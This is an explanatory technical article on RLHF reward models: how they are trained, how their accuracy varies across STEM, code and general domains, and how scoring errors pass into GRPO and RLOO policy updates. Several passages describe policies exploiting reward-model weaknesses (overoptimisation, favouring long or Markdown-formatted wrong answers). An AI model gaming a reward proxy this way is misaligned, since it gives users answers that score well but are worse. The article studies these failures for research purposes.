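# Reward models as imperfect stand-ins for human preference: what uneven accuracy across STEM and general domains does to a policy trained against them

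## What a reward model learns and how a policy is trained on it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Pre-training on large amounts of text teaches the model to continue a passage, and imitating worked examples then teaches it to respond to requests. Neither step measures which of two competent answers a reader would prefer. For most requests, nobody can write a formula for that preference, but people can usually compare two answers and pick one. RLHF uses these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy, because it assigns a probability to every answer it could write to a given prompt.

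Reward models are more reliable on some subjects than others. One that ranks everyday advice well may do worse on physics derivations, and a single training run often mixes both kinds of prompts. What the policy learns from such a run depends on what the reward model's score measures and how the training algorithm uses it.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes an open dataset of such pairs built by the chip company NVIDIA. The team took prompts from two public collections of real chatbot conversations and had two different language models, from a pool of 17, answer each prompt. Three to five people then independently graded each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with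 no zero, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could also declare both answers invalid, and the team removed any pair that received even one such verdict. For each remaining pair, the team kept the three grades closest together, discarded the pair if those grades differed by more than two steps, and rounded their average to a whole number. Pairs whose average rounded to zero stayed in the published dataset of 40,476 pairs, but the team left them out when training reward models.

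To turn pairs into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared two at a time. It assumes that every answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the probability of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

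Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace the Bradley–Terry formula to economists' models of choice. Suppose a person perceives each answer's value with some random error and picks the answer that seems more valuable at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula gives the exact probability that the person picks each answer.

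Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which annotators chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and the other 1.0. The difference is 1, so the model assigns a probability of σ(1), or about 0.73, to people preferring the higher-scored answer. If the annotators did prefer it, the loss is 0.31, and a training step widens the difference a little. If they preferred the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and the step narrows the difference, with a gradient nearly three times as large.

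The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced by a small layer that outputs a single number. This number has no natural zero, so adding 100 to both scores in the example changes nothing. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the training data don't determine how scores on one prompt compare with scores on another. If a chemistry answer scores 4 and a poem scores 2, the chemistry answer isn't necessarily better of its kind.

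Under the formula, the difference between two scores reflects how reliably people would choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. A small improvement that everyone notices therefore produces a wide margin. Even when annotators record how strong their preference is, as NVIDIA's did, the most common practice is to reduce the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some developers have used preference strength in training. For Llama 2, Meta required a wider score difference where annotators had expressed a stronger preference, but it dropped this requirement for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Wang and colleagues also used preference strength, through a scaled version of the loss.

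### Pairwise accuracy

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Some benchmarks compare one good answer with several bad ones and count a success only if the good answer scores higher than all of them. This lowers the guessing rate, so percentages from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. Pairwise accuracy is popular because it requires only preference labels, not numerical ratings of each answer's true quality.

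Ranking accuracy ignores the size of the margin. A reward model loses the same single point whether it puts a wrong answer ahead by 0.01 or by 5. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, object that ranking accuracy therefore counts every misranking as equally harmful. An alternative is squared error, the average squared distance between the model's score and the true value, but *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that the two measures are in general incomparable. For example, multiplying every score by ten leaves all rankings intact but can greatly increase the squared error, while swapping two answers of almost equal quality counts as a full ranking error but adds almost nothing to the squared error.

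A reward model's accuracy also depends on the pairs used to measure it. Benchmarks use fixed prompts and past answers from various models, but during training the reward model scores the current policy's answers to the training prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that the measured accuracy may mislead when these answers differ substantially from the benchmark's.

### What training maximises

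With a reward model in hand, the developer could simply look for the policy with the highest average score. In practice the objective includes a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here π is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under π to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient β controls how strongly this movement is penalised. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that shares its title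 with the textbook, that without some restraint the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. In the extreme this produces overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

The objective has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With β = 1, scoring one point more than a rival multiplies an answer's odds against that rival by about 2.7; with β = 0.1, it multiplies them by roughly 22,000. Score margins therefore matter a great deal, though pairwise accuracy ignores them. A misranking by 0.01 points barely shifts the odds, while a misranking by 5 can decide which answer the policy favours. Developers can only approximate this ideal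 policy, because normalising the probabilities would require summing over every possible answer.

The simplest approach, best-of-*n* sampling, leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes *n* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger *n* makes the batch more likely to contain a strong answer, but also more likely to contain an answer whose score is too high. Only the order of the scores matters, because the system returns the top answer however small its lead. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the winning answers, which is called rejection sampling.

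Policy-gradient training changes the weights. The policy writes an answer, the algorithm computes a number *A* called the advantage, which says how much better the answer scored than some baseline, and the weights move in proportion to

$$A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes this answer more probable. The advantage is the only measure of the answer's quality in the update, and it moves the policy in that direction if it is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

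Algorithms differ mainly in the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard choice in early RLHF systems, trains an additional network to predict the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without that network. The policy writes a group of *G* answers to the same prompt (64 in DeepSeek's own runs), and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

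$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

When the reward model scores only the finished answer, every token (a word or word fragment) in that answer receives the same advantage. GRPO also limits how far one update can change a token's probability and adds the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each answer with the average of the others in its group and skips the division:

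$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued for using RLOO in RLHF. They treat the entire answer as one action, because the reward model scores only finished answers, and subtract the KL penalty from the score. Leaving an answer's own score out of its baseline keeps the estimated gradient unbiased. For a group of *G* answers, the RLOO advantage equals the score minus the group mean, times *G*/(*G* − 1), so it differs from GRPO's advantage mainly in not being divided by the standard deviation.

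For example, four answers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.87. GRPO gives them advantages of roughly −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, and RLOO gives −2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4. If all four scores are divided by ten, the GRPO advantages stay the same, while RLOO's also shrink to a tenth. If a reward model spreads its scores widely on chat prompts and narrowly on physics prompts, RLOO makes smaller updates on physics, while GRPO makes updates of similar size on both, whether or not the narrow spread carries information.

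Both methods subtract a baseline specific to the prompt, so it doesn't matter that the reward model's scores have no fixed zero point. If the reward model scores all chemistry answers three points too high, the excess cancels. The policy is therefore trained only on how the reward model orders and spaces the policy's own answers to each prompt.

### Why the score is a proxy

A reward model is imperfect in three separate ways, so a high score does not guarantee a good answer. In a given subject, one of these can be a problem while the other two are not.

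Annotators do not always prefer the better response. They can overlook an algebra mistake in a fluent derivation or reward a confident tone. Their instructions also shape the labels. For programming prompts, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style, in addition to the general guidelines, so those labels reflect more than whether the program works. Annotators also disagree with one another. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a reliability parameter, which multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. They note that a single parameter per person may be too crude, because someone can be much more reliable on one type of prompt than on another. Differences between subjects can therefore enter the data before anyone trains a network.

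There is also a gap between the annotators and the fitted model. The network learns from a finite number of comparisons, and the formula assumes that a single scale underlies all of them. If half the annotators want brevity and half want detail, one number per answer can only average their preferences. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset measures only this gap, because the held-out labels come from the same annotators and share their mistakes, and the held-out answers come from the same pool of models.

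The remaining gap is between the reward model's training pairs and the answers the policy later writes. The answers in NVIDIA's pairs came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, from families such as Gemma, Mistral and Phi. Wang and colleagues then used their reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is not among the 17. Even a policy whose answers start out close to the training pairs moves away from them during training, towards whatever scores highly, including answers that score highly by mistake. DeepSeek's researchers allowed for this in an iterative version of GRPO by generating new reward-model training data from the current policy's answers and continuing to train the reward model on it, with 10% older data mixed in. New pairs improve coverage but don't fix errors in the labels, which the same annotators would repeat in a new round.

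### What counts as a domain

In this literature, a domain is a class of prompts that the makers of a dataset or benchmark have put under one label. HelpSteer3-Preference has four domains: General (46.0% of the pairs), Code (21.9%), Multilingual (19.9%) and STEM, for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (12.2%). The boundaries are partly a matter of convenience, since a physics question in Korean could belong to both STEM and Multilingual. The label also determines who grades the responses. Wang and colleagues required graders to have a relevant degree for STEM, work experience in software engineering for Code, and fluency in the language for Multilingual.

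STEM includes both prompts whose answers a program can check and prompts that require a judgement of quality. A request for the pH of a given solution has one right value, so a verifier, a program that compares the policy's result with a reference answer, can check it without any model of human preference. Such checks are imperfect too. Shang and colleagues point out that reward functions for mathematics usually do not check intermediate steps and can misread the format of an answer. A request to explain to a first-year student why a buffer solution resists changes in pH has no reference answer. Many explanations would do, and they differ in correctness, order, emphasis and fit to the reader. For such prompts, the training signal has to come from a judgement of quality, which in standard RLHF is the reward model's score. A single accuracy figure for STEM averages over both kinds of prompt.

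## How accuracy differs between domains, and why

HelpSteer3-Preference allows some comparison between subjects because Wang and colleagues sorted its prompts by subject before anyone graded an answer. The General subset has 18,638 pairs, STEM 4,918, Code 8,857 and Multilingual 8,063. The subsets also differ in where their prompts came from and who managed the annotators. The General and STEM prompts came from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that runs to April 2024. The Code and Multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, which ends a year earlier, when chatbots were weaker and people may have asked them for simpler things. Scale AI managed the annotators for General, STEM and Code, and a firm called Translated managed those for Multilingual. The annotators, more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions, could check facts with a search engine but could not use a language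 model.

### Agreement among annotators

The team measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The weighting counts a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" far more heavily than one between two slight preferences. Kappa was 0.896 for General, 0.894 for STEM, 0.897 for Code and 0.857 for Multilingual.

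These figures describe the data after the team dropped outlying grades and contested pairs, which raises agreement in every subset. So we can't tell from them whether the STEM annotators originally disagreed more than the General ones. Agreement also doesn't make a label correct, since three graders can miss the same sign error.

The annotators' written justifications give some idea of what they were rewarding. Words about correctness, such as "accurate" or "wrong", appeared in 62.4% of the STEM justifications, 55.1% of the Code ones and 49.4% of the General ones. Words about length or detail were most common in Code, at 38.0%, against 31.3% in General. Both kinds of words were less common in Multilingual, but its justifications were also much shorter. Its grades clustered around "no difference", while grades in the other three subsets peaked at "better" in one direction or the other. Wang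 and colleagues suspect that the two companies trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Some of the apparent difference between subjects may therefore come from which company supplied the annotations.

### What the reward models scored

The team trained reward models on different combinations of the subsets, all starting from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and tested them on two outside benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The main English model used the General, STEM and Code subsets together. All figures are pairwise accuracies in per cent.

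| Training data | RM-Bench: chat | maths | code | safety | JudgeBench: knowledge | reasoning | maths | coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General + STEM + Code (English model) | 75.4 | 84.5 | 69.3 | 90.4 | 70.8 | 76.5 | 82.1 | 66.7 |
| General only | 71.9 | 79.8 | 63.1 | 93.5 | 63.6 | 76.5 | 82.1 | 59.5 |
| STEM only | 70.9 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 94.3 | 63.0 | 75.5 | 75.0 | 66.7 |
| Code only | 67.3 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 89.8 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 54.8 |
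| Multilingual only | 86.2 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 94.1 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 82.1 | 59.5 |
| All four subsets | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 63.0 | 69.4 | 82.1 | 71.4 |

The column headings are the benchmarks' categories, not the dataset's subsets. Neither benchmark has a STEM or General category, and the English model's 84.5% on RM-Bench maths is not its accuracy on STEM pairs. Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of each subset for validation but did not publish the model's accuracy on those pairs, so their results don't show whether STEM and General are the hardest of the four subsets.

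In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on HelpSteer3 pairs. They measured 79.3% accuracy on 915 held-out pairs from the same source, without splitting the result by subject. An overall figure can hide a wide gap between domains. If 12% of the test pairs are STEM, as in the full dataset, a STEM accuracy ten points below the rest lowers the average by only 1.2 points.

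### Why the ranking of domains changes with the benchmark

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects a small error. In the chat category, GPT-4o wrote the good answer, and the bad one is a copy with a mistake inserted, sometimes by changing a single word. People confirmed that one version was right and the other wrong. The code category uses HumanEvalPack, a set of short programming problems with bugs added by hand. The answers come in three styles: concise, verbose, and verbose with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. A pair counts as easy when only the better answer has the extra length or formatting, and hard when only the worse answer has it.

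Each pair in JudgeBench contains a correct and an incorrect answer, and its coding problems come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Answers get no credit for good comments or a clear layout. The benchmark is also small. Its published percentages are consistent with 154 knowledge pairs, 98 reasoning pairs, 56 maths pairs and 42 coding pairs, so one coding pair changes the coding score by 2.4 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on the English model's coding score is about 14 points either way.

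Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, changed the format as well as the content. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. Each domain has its own way of deciding which answers are bad:

- **Factuality** uses answers that two language models, judging independently, both called accurate or both called inaccurate.
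- **Precise instruction following** adds a constraint to the prompt, such as avoiding the letter "u", and a program checks whether each answer obeys it.
- **Maths** takes the majority answer as a first guide to what is correct, and the team then checked every item by hand. The questions include physics and chemistry, so this "maths" is closer to STEM than the name suggests.
- **Safety** tests whether the reward model favours refusing or complying in line with a written rubric.
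- **Focus** sets an answer to the real prompt against answers to slightly altered versions of it.
- **Ties** has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a gap wider than the spread among the right answers.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an open reward model with scores on all three benchmarks, looks weak in maths on RM-Bench but strongest in maths on JudgeBench. On RM-Bench it reached 59.2% in maths, compared with 71.8% in chat. On JudgeBench maths was its best category, at 83.9%. Its 70.5% in maths on RewardBench 2 is no worse than that, because each item there requires three comparisons. If those comparisons were independent, 70.5% would correspond to a pairwise accuracy of about 89%.

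The ranking of domains by accuracy also differs between reward models on the same benchmark. On RM-Bench, the Skywork model was more accurate in chat than in maths, and the reverse was true of NVIDIA's English model. Both were least accurate in code. Checking a claim such as "reward models are weak at STEM" therefore requires knowing which model and which set of pairs it refers to.

Benchmarks can also measure the wrong skill. In the original RewardBench, which RewardBench 2 replaces, the correct maths answers put the result in a box and the incorrect ones put it after a heading, so a reward model could rank the pairs correctly without doing any maths. Wang and colleagues cited this flaw, and the best models' scores of over 95%, as reasons for dropping the benchmark.

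### Missing knowledge

A reward model can't reliably penalize a faulty derivation if it can't detect the error. A standard reward model has little ability to check for errors because it processes the answer and computes a score in one pass, with about as much computation as generating a single token. It can't redo a calculation before scoring the answer.

Results from code fit this explanation. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, trained reward models ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on the same code preferences. The largest model was much better than the smallest at telling working code from broken code (94.3% accuracy, up from 82.8%), but only slightly better at picking the faster of two programs (85.0%, up from 81.9%).

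RewardBench 2 shows something similar for maths. The general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 89.8%, while the best purpose-trained reward model near the top of the ranking scored 77.6%. The order reversed in the focus domain, which tests whether a judge notices off-topic answers. There Gemini scored 80.5% and the reward model 98.4%. Being able to solve the problem seems to matter a good deal for judging maths answers and much less for noticing off-topic ones.

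Reward models can be inaccurate even when a task takes no expertise to judge. Only three of the 21 leading models in the RewardBench 2 ranking scored above 55% on precise instruction following, which tests instructions such as avoiding the letter "u".

### Labels that reward more than correctness

The model that Wang and colleagues trained only on the Code subset did worse on code than its training data would suggest. It scored 54.8% on JudgeBench coding, close to chance, and 65.5% on RM-Bench code, below the 68.5% of the model trained only on STEM pairs. But it had the highest JudgeBench knowledge score in the table above.

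The team attributes this to annotators and benchmarks judging code by different criteria. The Code annotators considered comments and style as well as whether the code worked, while both benchmarks score only whether it works, and the HumanEvalPack solutions often have no comments at all. The code-only model's results on RM-Bench support this explanation. It scored 94.0% on easy pairs, the highest of any model in the study, but 52.2% on hard pairs, where the faulty answer is better presented.

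The JudgeBench figure is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because the gap between 54.8% and the English model's 66.7% is only five pairs out of 42. The RM-Bench results support the same explanation with more data, so it is probably right, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

A developer who wants readable code may be satisfied with a reward model that gives credit for comments, so not all of this is error. It's a problem when a well-commented program that fails scores above a plain one that works, and an overall "code accuracy" figure doesn't show how often that happens. Paul and colleagues built a benchmark of about 8,900 code pairs that separates the criteria. NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored 88.8% on whether code works, 73.3% on security, 66.4% on memory use, 65.8% on readability and 61.3% on speed. That 27.5-point spread within code is wider than the gap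 between the English model's best and worst RM-Bench categories.

### Length and formatting

RM-Bench can isolate the effect of presentation because it includes the same content in different styles. When both answers were concise, the English model scored the correct one higher in 84.6% of pairs. This fell to 59.8% when only the incorrect answer was verbose, and to 54.9% when the incorrect answer also had Markdown. So in at least 24.8% of pairs, making the incorrect answer longer was enough to change which answer the model scored higher.

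The model trained on multilingual data was much steadier than the English model. Its win rate fell from 84.7% when both answers were concise to 78.3% when the incorrect answer was verbose, and to 76.7% when that answer also used Markdown. It scored 80.0% on the hard pairs overall, against 71.1% for the English model, but the English model did better on the easy pairs, by 92.1% to 86.5%. The multilingual model's largest lead was in chat, at 10.8 points, and it was slightly behind in maths and code. Some of the English model's apparent weakness in chat may therefore come from a preference for long answers.

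The likely source is the training data. In the Code subset, the preferred answers were on average 19.4% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 10.6% in STEM, 8.7% in General and 3.6% in Multilingual. Annotators favored longer answers on average even though their guidelines told them to choose the shorter answer when two were tied. Longer answers often contain more useful material, so a reward model that learns to favor them has picked up a real pattern, but that pattern fails when someone lengthens a wrong answer.

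This explanation fits formatting less well. Preferred answers in the Multilingual subset had more than three times as many headings as rejected ones, a larger relative gap than in any other subset, and the gap in bold text was also the largest. Yet the model trained on this subset was less sensitive to Markdown than the other model. What a reward model learns to rely on evidently depends on more than the average differences between preferred and rejected answers.

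### Scarce data

The results don't track the number of training pairs in each subset. STEM is the smallest subset and General is nearly four times as large, yet the model trained only on STEM scored about the same on RM-Bench maths as the one trained only on General (79.9% and 79.8%), and it was 5.4 points better on code. More STEM data might still help.

The model trained on all four subsets had an accuracy of 82.7% on RM-Bench maths. Leaving out STEM lowered this to 75.8%. Leaving out General lowered it to 74.1%, even though STEM was still included, and leaving out Code hardly changed it. Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point separately for each model, so tuning could explain part of these differences. At most, the comparison suggests that General pairs, as well as STEM ones, help a model judge maths.

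A dataset's coverage can matter more than its size. *Themis* compares two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the same Qwen3 family. Skywork's general-purpose model scored 87.3% on whether code works, 75.0% on security and 64.6% on speed. The model Paul and colleagues trained on more than 350,000 code preferences labelled by criterion scored 91.8%, 93.3% and 83.7%. The gain was smallest on correctness, which ordinary preference data already covers fairly well. Part of the advantage must come from the similarity between the training and test data, since the team mined both from GitHub in the same way, although the test data came from different repositories and later dates.

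### Shift between datasets

A reward model's accuracy on one dataset often doesn't carry over to another, even when both are meant to measure the same thing. Le and colleagues took the reward model that scored 79.3% on HelpSteer3 and tested it on two other helpfulness datasets without further training. It scored 73.5% on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, and 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, an earlier set of human comparisons.

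Only part of that 18-point fall on Anthropic Helpful is a failure to transfer. A reward model of the same size trained on Anthropic Helpful itself scored just 72.6% there, so about 7 points come from the test set being harder or having noisier labels. The remaining 12 come from training on different data. Because the datasets differ in several ways, Le and colleagues don't attribute this loss to any single difference. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the prompts, annotators and instructions also differ.

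Accuracy can fall further when the subject changes. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained reward models on top of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Those trained on general chat averaged 75.2% on new chat pairs and 62.1% on maths and code. Those trained on maths learned to recognise correct solutions to one kind of problem, averaging 97.1% on new maths pairs from the same source, but they averaged 50.5% on chat and code, which is no better than guessing.

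Accuracy also depends on how a reward model computes its score. Razin and colleagues compared the standard design, which adds a scoring layer, with implicit reward models, which derive the score from how much training has raised the probability of the answer. When both kinds were trained on the same chat data from the same starting models, the implicit models were less accurate than the standard ones on new chat pairs, at 64.6%, but more accurate on maths and code, at 72.0%. They also lost accuracy when the team paraphrased or translated the answers. So one reward model can be more accurate on chat and another on maths and code, even when both have the same training data.

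### Reward models that write a critique first

A generative reward model writes an assessment of the answers before scoring them, which gives it more room to check them than a model that scores in a single pass. Wang and colleagues trained generative reward models with GRPO on the same preference data, penalising them according to how far their predicted grades were from the human grades.

On RM-Bench, the generative version of the English model improved maths from 84.5% to 92.7% and code from 69.3% to 74.7%. Safety stayed at 90.4% and chat fell from 75.4% to 73.6%, so the gap between maths and chat grew from 9 points to 19. On JudgeBench, coding rose from 66.7% to 85.7%, or eight more pairs out of 42, while knowledge and reasoning each fell by a few points. Using more computation to average the scores from 32 separate critiques helped where an answer can be worked out, raising JudgeBench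 coding to 88.1% and reasoning to 79.6%, but RM-Bench chat stayed at 73.6%.

Writing a critique was not enough to make a model accurate. The successful models started from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, which NVIDIA had already trained on reasoning tasks. A generative model trained on all four subsets and started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 70.8% on RM-Bench maths and 45.2% on JudgeBench coding, compared with 91.4% and 76.2% for the reasoning model. The comparison with the standard reward models therefore doesn't isolate the effect of critiques, because the starting model changed as well.

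Training the standard English model took 24 node-hours on machines with eight H100 chips each, and training the generative version took 2,074. The generative version also needs more than 100 times as much computation per judgement, and averaging 32 critiques multiplies that by 32. Wang and colleagues considered it much less practical for RLHF and thought it more useful for small evaluations.

*Themis* tested generative models on code by having them grade one answer at a time, without a reference solution, and most did poorly. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, which ranked second on RewardBench 2 with 82.1%, scored only 27.9% on this test. Paul and colleagues attribute the poor results to the coarseness of grades written as text, and a score so far below 50% may mean that the model often gave both answers the same grade. NVIDIA's prompt lets the model see two answers together and rank them, which may explain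 its much better coding results.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Written critiques let researchers compare a model's stated reasons with a person's. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this by sampling 250 examples from each of HelpSteer3's four domains. They had GPT-5 break the annotators' explanations into separate points and kept the examples with three to seven points. Each of 19 language models then judged the response pairs and listed its five main reasons. Another model matched the two lists, counting each reason only once. The team defines a model's rationale consistency as the share of human points it recovers.

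OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a 100-character limit. Both models picked the annotators' preferred answer. o3 noted that the other answer broke the limit and never named the product. o3-mini cited the winning answer's emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" heading among its reasons, none of which matched the four the annotators gave. It could have praised a wrong answer for the same emoji and heading.

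Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human points. A valid reason that the annotator left out earns no credit, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's reasoning was bad. The reasons a model lists may also differ from what produced its verdict. The measure can't be applied to standard reward models, which output a number without reasons. For those, the closest substitutes are tests like RM-Bench's, which vary the style of responses.

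Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that training a generative reward model on verdicts alone lowered its rationale consistency. They reversed the decline by multiplying the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the human reasons, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons received no reward. Rationale consistency rose from 25% to 37%, and the model reached 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, about 3 and 7 points above the versions trained on verdicts alone.

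## How a scoring error becomes a training update

A reward model's score affects the policy only through the advantage, the number that determines whether an update makes an answer more or less probable. The harm from a scoring error therefore depends on how the training algorithm turns scores into advantages and on whether the error recurs.

### One comparison between two answers

The smallest GRPO group has two answers. Suppose one is better than the other. The group mean lies halfway between their scores and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the higher-scoring answer always gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1. If the reward model ranks such pairs correctly with probability *a*, the better answer's average advantage is

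$$a\cdot(+1) + (1-a)\cdot(-1) = 2a-1$$

A reward model's accuracy minus its error rate is 0.70 at 85% accuracy and 0.30 at 65%. If these are its accuracies on chat and physics respectively, the average push towards the better answer is more than twice as strong on chat. The physics updates are also noisier, since more of them point the wrong way. Physics needs nearly ten times as many comparisons for the average push to stand out as clearly from the noise.

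The calculation assumes that the reward model's benchmark accuracy holds for the policy's own answers. Benchmarks usually pair a sound answer with a flawed one, but two answers from the same policy are often about equally good or share the same mistake, which makes them harder to rank. If neither answer is better, GRPO still makes the higher-scoring one more likely and the other less likely, even though the difference in score doesn't reflect quality.

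The effect of scoring errors on the policy depends on how they are spread across prompts. A reward model that is 65% accurate on physics might have a 65% chance of ranking each pair correctly, or it might rank every pair correctly on 65% of the prompts and wrongly on the other 35%. The average push toward the better answer is 0.30 (0.65 − 0.35) in both cases. In the first case, the policy improves slowly on all the prompts. In the second, it improves quickly on most of them but gets steadily worse on the rest, and longer training widens the gap.

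Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the margin between two answers' scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 5 points means a 99.3% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, while a margin of 0.01 means barely more than 50%. GRPO gives both pairs advantages of +1 and −1, so a nearly even preference counts as much as a nearly certain one. RLOO, which skips the division, gives advantages of ±5 and ±0.01.

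GRPO loses the margin in larger groups too, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall spread of the scores. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, but it matters only when the spread is about as small as the constant. On prompts where the reward model's scores don't separate good answers from bad, the spread may be mostly noise, so RLOO's smaller updates are safer. But because RLOO's updates grow with the margin, a bad answer scored far above the others produces an especially large update in the wrong direction.

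### Pass/fail rewards and the sign of *J*

Most experiments on faulty rewards use a verifier that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does with such a verifier when its verdicts are sometimes wrong. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Their difference is Youden's index:

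$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1. At 0, the verifier passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, and below 0 it passes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

Let *p* be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. Rad and colleagues used a mean-field approximation, which follows the average update and ignores the luck of which answers the policy happens to sample. With one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, *p* changes at the rate

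$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. If *J* is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the policy only drifts. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. The factor *p*²(1 − *p*)² shrinks to nothing when the policy is almost always right or almost always wrong, so learning is fastest on prompts of middling difficulty. A policy that never writes a correct answer can't learn one this way.

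According to this result, the size of a positive *J* affects only the speed of learning. A verifier with a *J* of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one but reaches the same end point. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the unit test results as correct and flipped them at chosen rates, with five runs per setting. Before training, the policy solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

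| *J* | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

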